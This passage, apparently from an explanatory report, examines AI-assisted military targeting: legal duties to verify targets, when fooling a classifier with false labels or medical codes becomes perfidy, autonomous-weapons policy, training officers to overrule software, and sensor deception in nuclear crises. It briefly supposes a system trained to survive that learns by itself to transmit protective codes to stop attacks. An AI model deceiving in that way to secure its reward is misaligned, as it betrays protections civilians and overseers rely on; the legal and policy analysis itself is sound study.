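| Ignored warning | A dated objection in the file | A rule that whoever approves the strike must answer objections |

The mistaken intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, described earlier, is another error not known to have been caused by deception. Wattan, a Palestinian news agency, reports that the mistake was discovered only after American forces had begun moving to force an inspection, and that one source thought the mistake had nearly started a war.

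Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the research institute CNA, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. One such feature could be a date on every record, with a warning when the newest image is older than, say, six months. This would be much easier to build than a reliable decoy detector.

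### The duty to verify a target

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but states widely accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds everyone.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The United States long disputed that the presumption about objects was customary law. But in 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available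 information indicates otherwise.

These rules concern doubt about whether a target is civilian, and a single score on a target list can hide that doubt. Suppose two objects each have a 60 per cent chance of being a launcher. The first also has a 39 per cent chance of being a dummy and a 1 per cent chance of being a civilian lorry. The second has a 1 per cent chance of being a dummy and a 39 per cent chance of being a civilian lorry. If neither is a launcher, firing at the first will most likely waste a missile, while firing at the second will very likely kill a driver. A display that showed only "launcher, 60 per cent" would leave out this difference, which is the one that matters most in law. The commander must also weigh expected harm to civilians nearby against the expected military advantage, which is smaller if the object may well be a dummy.

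States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, and the treaty sets no time limit or percentage. A battery commander under missile attack can check less than a planner with a month to spare. Backlogs make feasibility harder to judge because a force can create them itself, for example by buying software that produces 60 candidate targets an hour and employing enough people to check only 45. Such a backlog seems a poor excuse for hastily striking a building that will still be there tomorrow, though a better one if the target is a launcher about to fire.

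The deceiver may also carry some responsibility. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), Gary Corn, a law professor and former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, asks what follows if false signatures lead the enemy to attack a place where civilians happen to be. He points out that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists, known as Ruperts, over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches.

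Corn thinks the answer may depend on control. Under the Oslo Manual, a restatement of the law by experts, anyone who takes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for its use to the extent of that control. Steering a captured drone into a hospital would plainly count as control. Corrupting the enemy's decisions is much harder to describe that way, and Corn warns that doing so could relieve the attacker of its own duty to verify. He notes that the manual also allows for responsibility where the harm to civilians is foreseeable.

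Forged navigation signals fall between these cases. When Lima shifts a missile's coordinates so that it lands in a field, Ukraine influences where the missile falls but may not be able to choose the spot. If Russia did deliberately divert the drones that reached Latvia, it would have had similar influence. A force has less excuse if it knows its signals push weapons towards a town than if it knows only that they push weapons away from a power station.

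### Where a lawful ruse becomes perfidy

Most of the deception in the earlier examples is lawful. Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses of war, which it describes as acts that mislead an adversary without breaking international law or inviting him to trust in legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation (Price, 2020). An inflatable launcher, a striped truck and a false radar echo all clearly qualify as ruses.

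Perfidy is a narrower type of deception, in which someone leads an adversary to believe that the law entitles him to protection or requires him to give it, intending to betray that belief. The protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary this way. Price gives the example of soldiers who approach under a flag of truce and then attack.

Whether it is lawful to fool a classifier therefore depends largely on which wrong label the deceiver wants. A pattern that makes the classifier output "no vehicle" is camouflage. If the pattern produces the label "ambulance" and the vehicle then opens fire, that looks much more like perfidy. The label "bus" falls between the two. Article 37 lists pretending to be a civilian as an example of perfidy, but it requires an intention to exploit the protection civilians receive, and an owner who only wants a truck to survive the journey may not have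 that intention.

Lawyers disagree about how the law applies when no person sees the false sign. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's software labels the convoy medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches drones that kill the defenders.

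On a literal reading, this is not perfidy, because Article 37 refers to "confidence" and to leading an adversary to "believe", whereas a classifier only calculates a score. White and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that the rule exists to keep signs of protection reliable, and that software that holds fire because of such a sign has relied on it in every way that matters. If the law allowed the trick, the forces whose software most consistently held fire on ambulances would be the easiest to attack, which would give them a reason to make it ignore the signs.

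The same software can also repeat a successful deception across a whole fleet, while a human soldier can use only one false flag at a time. This strengthens the argument from purpose but doesn't remove the difficulty with the text. That difficulty matters most in a criminal court, because courts have to interpret crimes narrowly. A government deciding what its own forces may do has more freedom to follow the purpose.

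The gap is also smaller than the debate suggests, because Article 38 separately forbids improper use of the red cross and other recognised protective signs and signals, even if nobody is deceived or killed. If the convoy's codes count as recognised signals, transmitting them is unlawful however one reads Article 37. White and colleagues also raise a harder case, in which an attacker sends apparently random noise that happens to make the enemy's classifier report a medical convoy. The noise contains no recognised sign, so Article 38 may not apply, and only their broad reading of Article 37 would forbid the attack.

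A machine's lack of a mind raises a separate question about the deceiver. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, described perfidy as requiring "a mental state capable of consciousness and intentionality". The 2026 article looks for that intention in the people who design or direct the system. This works if they told the system to imitate an ambulance, but less well if it was rewarded in training for surviving and discovered by itself that medical codes stop attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) considers that possibility. A state could claim that the behaviour was an accident of learning, and investigators would need access to the software to test this. Continuing to use the system once the behaviour was known would be much harder to excuse.

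### Rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. That is looser than Defense One's 2025 description of the directive as the text that keeps people in charge. The directive also requires testing against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which would include new decoys and false signals if testers applied the requirement strictly. But it governs weapons, and software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, falls largely outside it.

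International rules are further off. The Seventh Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

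According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly.

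Deception bears directly on the first of these prohibitions because a weapon may behave predictably in trials and unpredictably once an enemy learns how to mislead it. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, complained that debates about norms lagged behind this problem. It also complicates the idea of a person as the "fail-safe", since a supervisor who sees only the deceived software's output has little reason to step in.

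### When to overrule the software

Chinese military writing is fairly specific about training people to disagree with software. Defense One describes an April 2025 article in PLA Daily that warned of commanders becoming dependent on technology and amplifying biases in the training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise spotting and rejecting bad advice. Later commentary called for instructors to record when an officer overrode a wrong recommendation and to have the officer explain why. Lieutenant General He Lei said in 2024 that decisions over life and death must stay with people.

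American sources agree on the need for human judgment. The Washington Institute says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, though this is one officer's view and not an order. Directive 3000.09 requires room for human judgment but doesn't specify when a commander should reject a target. Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher quoted by Wattan, wants the armed forces to train people in the limits of AI and set common standards for verifying its output. He also sees a paradox, because forces adopt these systems to decide faster, but checking them properly slows decisions down.

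The Chinese proposals are more concrete, but they are newspaper articles and don't show how often PLA officers actually overrule the software. Exercise data also feed into officers' performance scores. An officer who expects a bad mark for rejecting good advice may find it safer to follow the software, so the way instructors score mistakes could strongly affect how often officers overrule it.

Suppose a war game produces 100 target recommendations, 30 of them wrong. Officer A rejects 25 of the wrong ones but also 20 of the right ones, for a total of 25 errors. Officer B rejects 15 of the wrong ones and only 3 of the right ones, for a total of 18. If accepting a false target is five times as bad as rejecting a real one, A gets 45 penalty points and B gets 78. A force should set that ratio before the exercise, and use a different one for a dummy in the desert than for a lorry in a town.

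Guidance could also list the circumstances in which a commander should pause. It would probably include a target detected by only one type of sensor, a sudden jump in the number of detections, a viewing angle outside the range covered in tests, and a target record with no recent image to support it. Commanders would catch more errors with such a list than with general advice to stay alert, though an enemy who obtained it could deliberately trigger pauses. The force might therefore limit the pause to a few minutes when a launcher seems ready to fire, and set no limit for buildings.

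### Deceived sensors in a nuclear crisis

When the targets are nuclear missiles, a single missed launcher could destroy a city. Deception therefore has a value that it lacks in conventional war, and it also creates new dangers.

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), both at RAND, argued in *Military Deception* that AI may help those who hide forces more than those who look for them. A hider can measure its own equipment completely and use the data to train software that produces false signatures. In their method, one program generates fakes, a second tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other. The finder has to work from noisy data, some of it planted. It also has to track many objects by combining reports from many sensors, and existing methods do this with approximations that a deceiver might exploit. Geist and Blumenthal called the software that would plan such deceptions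 a "fog of war machine", but reported no trial of one.

Their article predicts "a more jittery world" and does not claim that any of this would make nuclear war less likely. The argument for stability also depends on the logic of deterrence, which holds that a country is safe from a disarming first strike as long as the attacker expects some of that country's missiles to survive.

Suppose a defender has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each one that it locates. If the attacker can locate each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. If decoys lower the probability of locating each launcher to 0.7, that chance falls to less than 0.1 per cent, and on average six launchers survive. The attacker should then be less tempted to strike, and the defender has less reason to fire early for fear of losing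 its missiles.

The opposing argument is that a country with deceived sensors may see an attack that is not happening. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a crisis, its owner might put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 per cent. By Bayes' rule, there is then a 91 per cent chance that an alarm is real. If forged signals have raised the false alarm rate to one day in 100, the chance falls to 50 per cent, but a leader who does not know about the forgery will still believe it is 91 per cent. A leader who does know may doubt the next alarm even if it is real.

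The two arguments partly concern different sensors. Hiding launchers from a surveillance satellite protects them, whereas forging signals in an early-warning radar frightens the country that owns it. Anyone who argues that deception can be stabilising has to assume that states will hide their launchers but not interfere with early warning. This may be hard to guarantee, since one satellite can be used for both surveillance and early warning, and a state whose satellite suddenly produces nonsensical data cannot easily tell whether the other side is hiding its forces or preparing to use them.

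The two views also differ on how leaders react to doubt. The argument for stability depends on attackers holding back because some missiles might survive, while the opposing view is that doubt makes leaders nervous and readier to act first. Geist and Blumenthal sometimes lean towards the second view. They expect states that cannot tell what an enemy is hiding to feel insecure, keep their forces at higher readiness and distrust even honest attempts at openness. Arms control would suffer too, because inspectors could never rule out a convincing fake.

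The war in Iran is some evidence that doubt does not always restrain an attacker. The United States went to war without a precise count of Iran's launchers and continued after learning about the dummies. But it was not facing nuclear retaliation, so missing a launcher was far less dangerous than it would be in a nuclear exchange.

A third difference is whether leaders know that their sensors are unreliable. An attacker that knows it can't find every launcher has good reason to wait. If decoys have convinced it that it has found all 20, it may strike with confidence and be wrong, which is the worst outcome for both sides. Deception that leaves the enemy visibly uncertain supports deterrence better than deception that persuades it of something false. But the deceiver can't fully control which of the two it produces, as with Plan Bodyguard and its opposite in 1941.

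Crisis simulations could test the assumption about doubt. Researchers would give every team the same ambiguous warning, tell half the teams that an enemy may have forged it, and compare how many in each group prepare to fire. The teams should include officers who have worked with real warning systems. Some runs should allow only ten minutes to decide, because a leader with hours to decide can ask for a second source.
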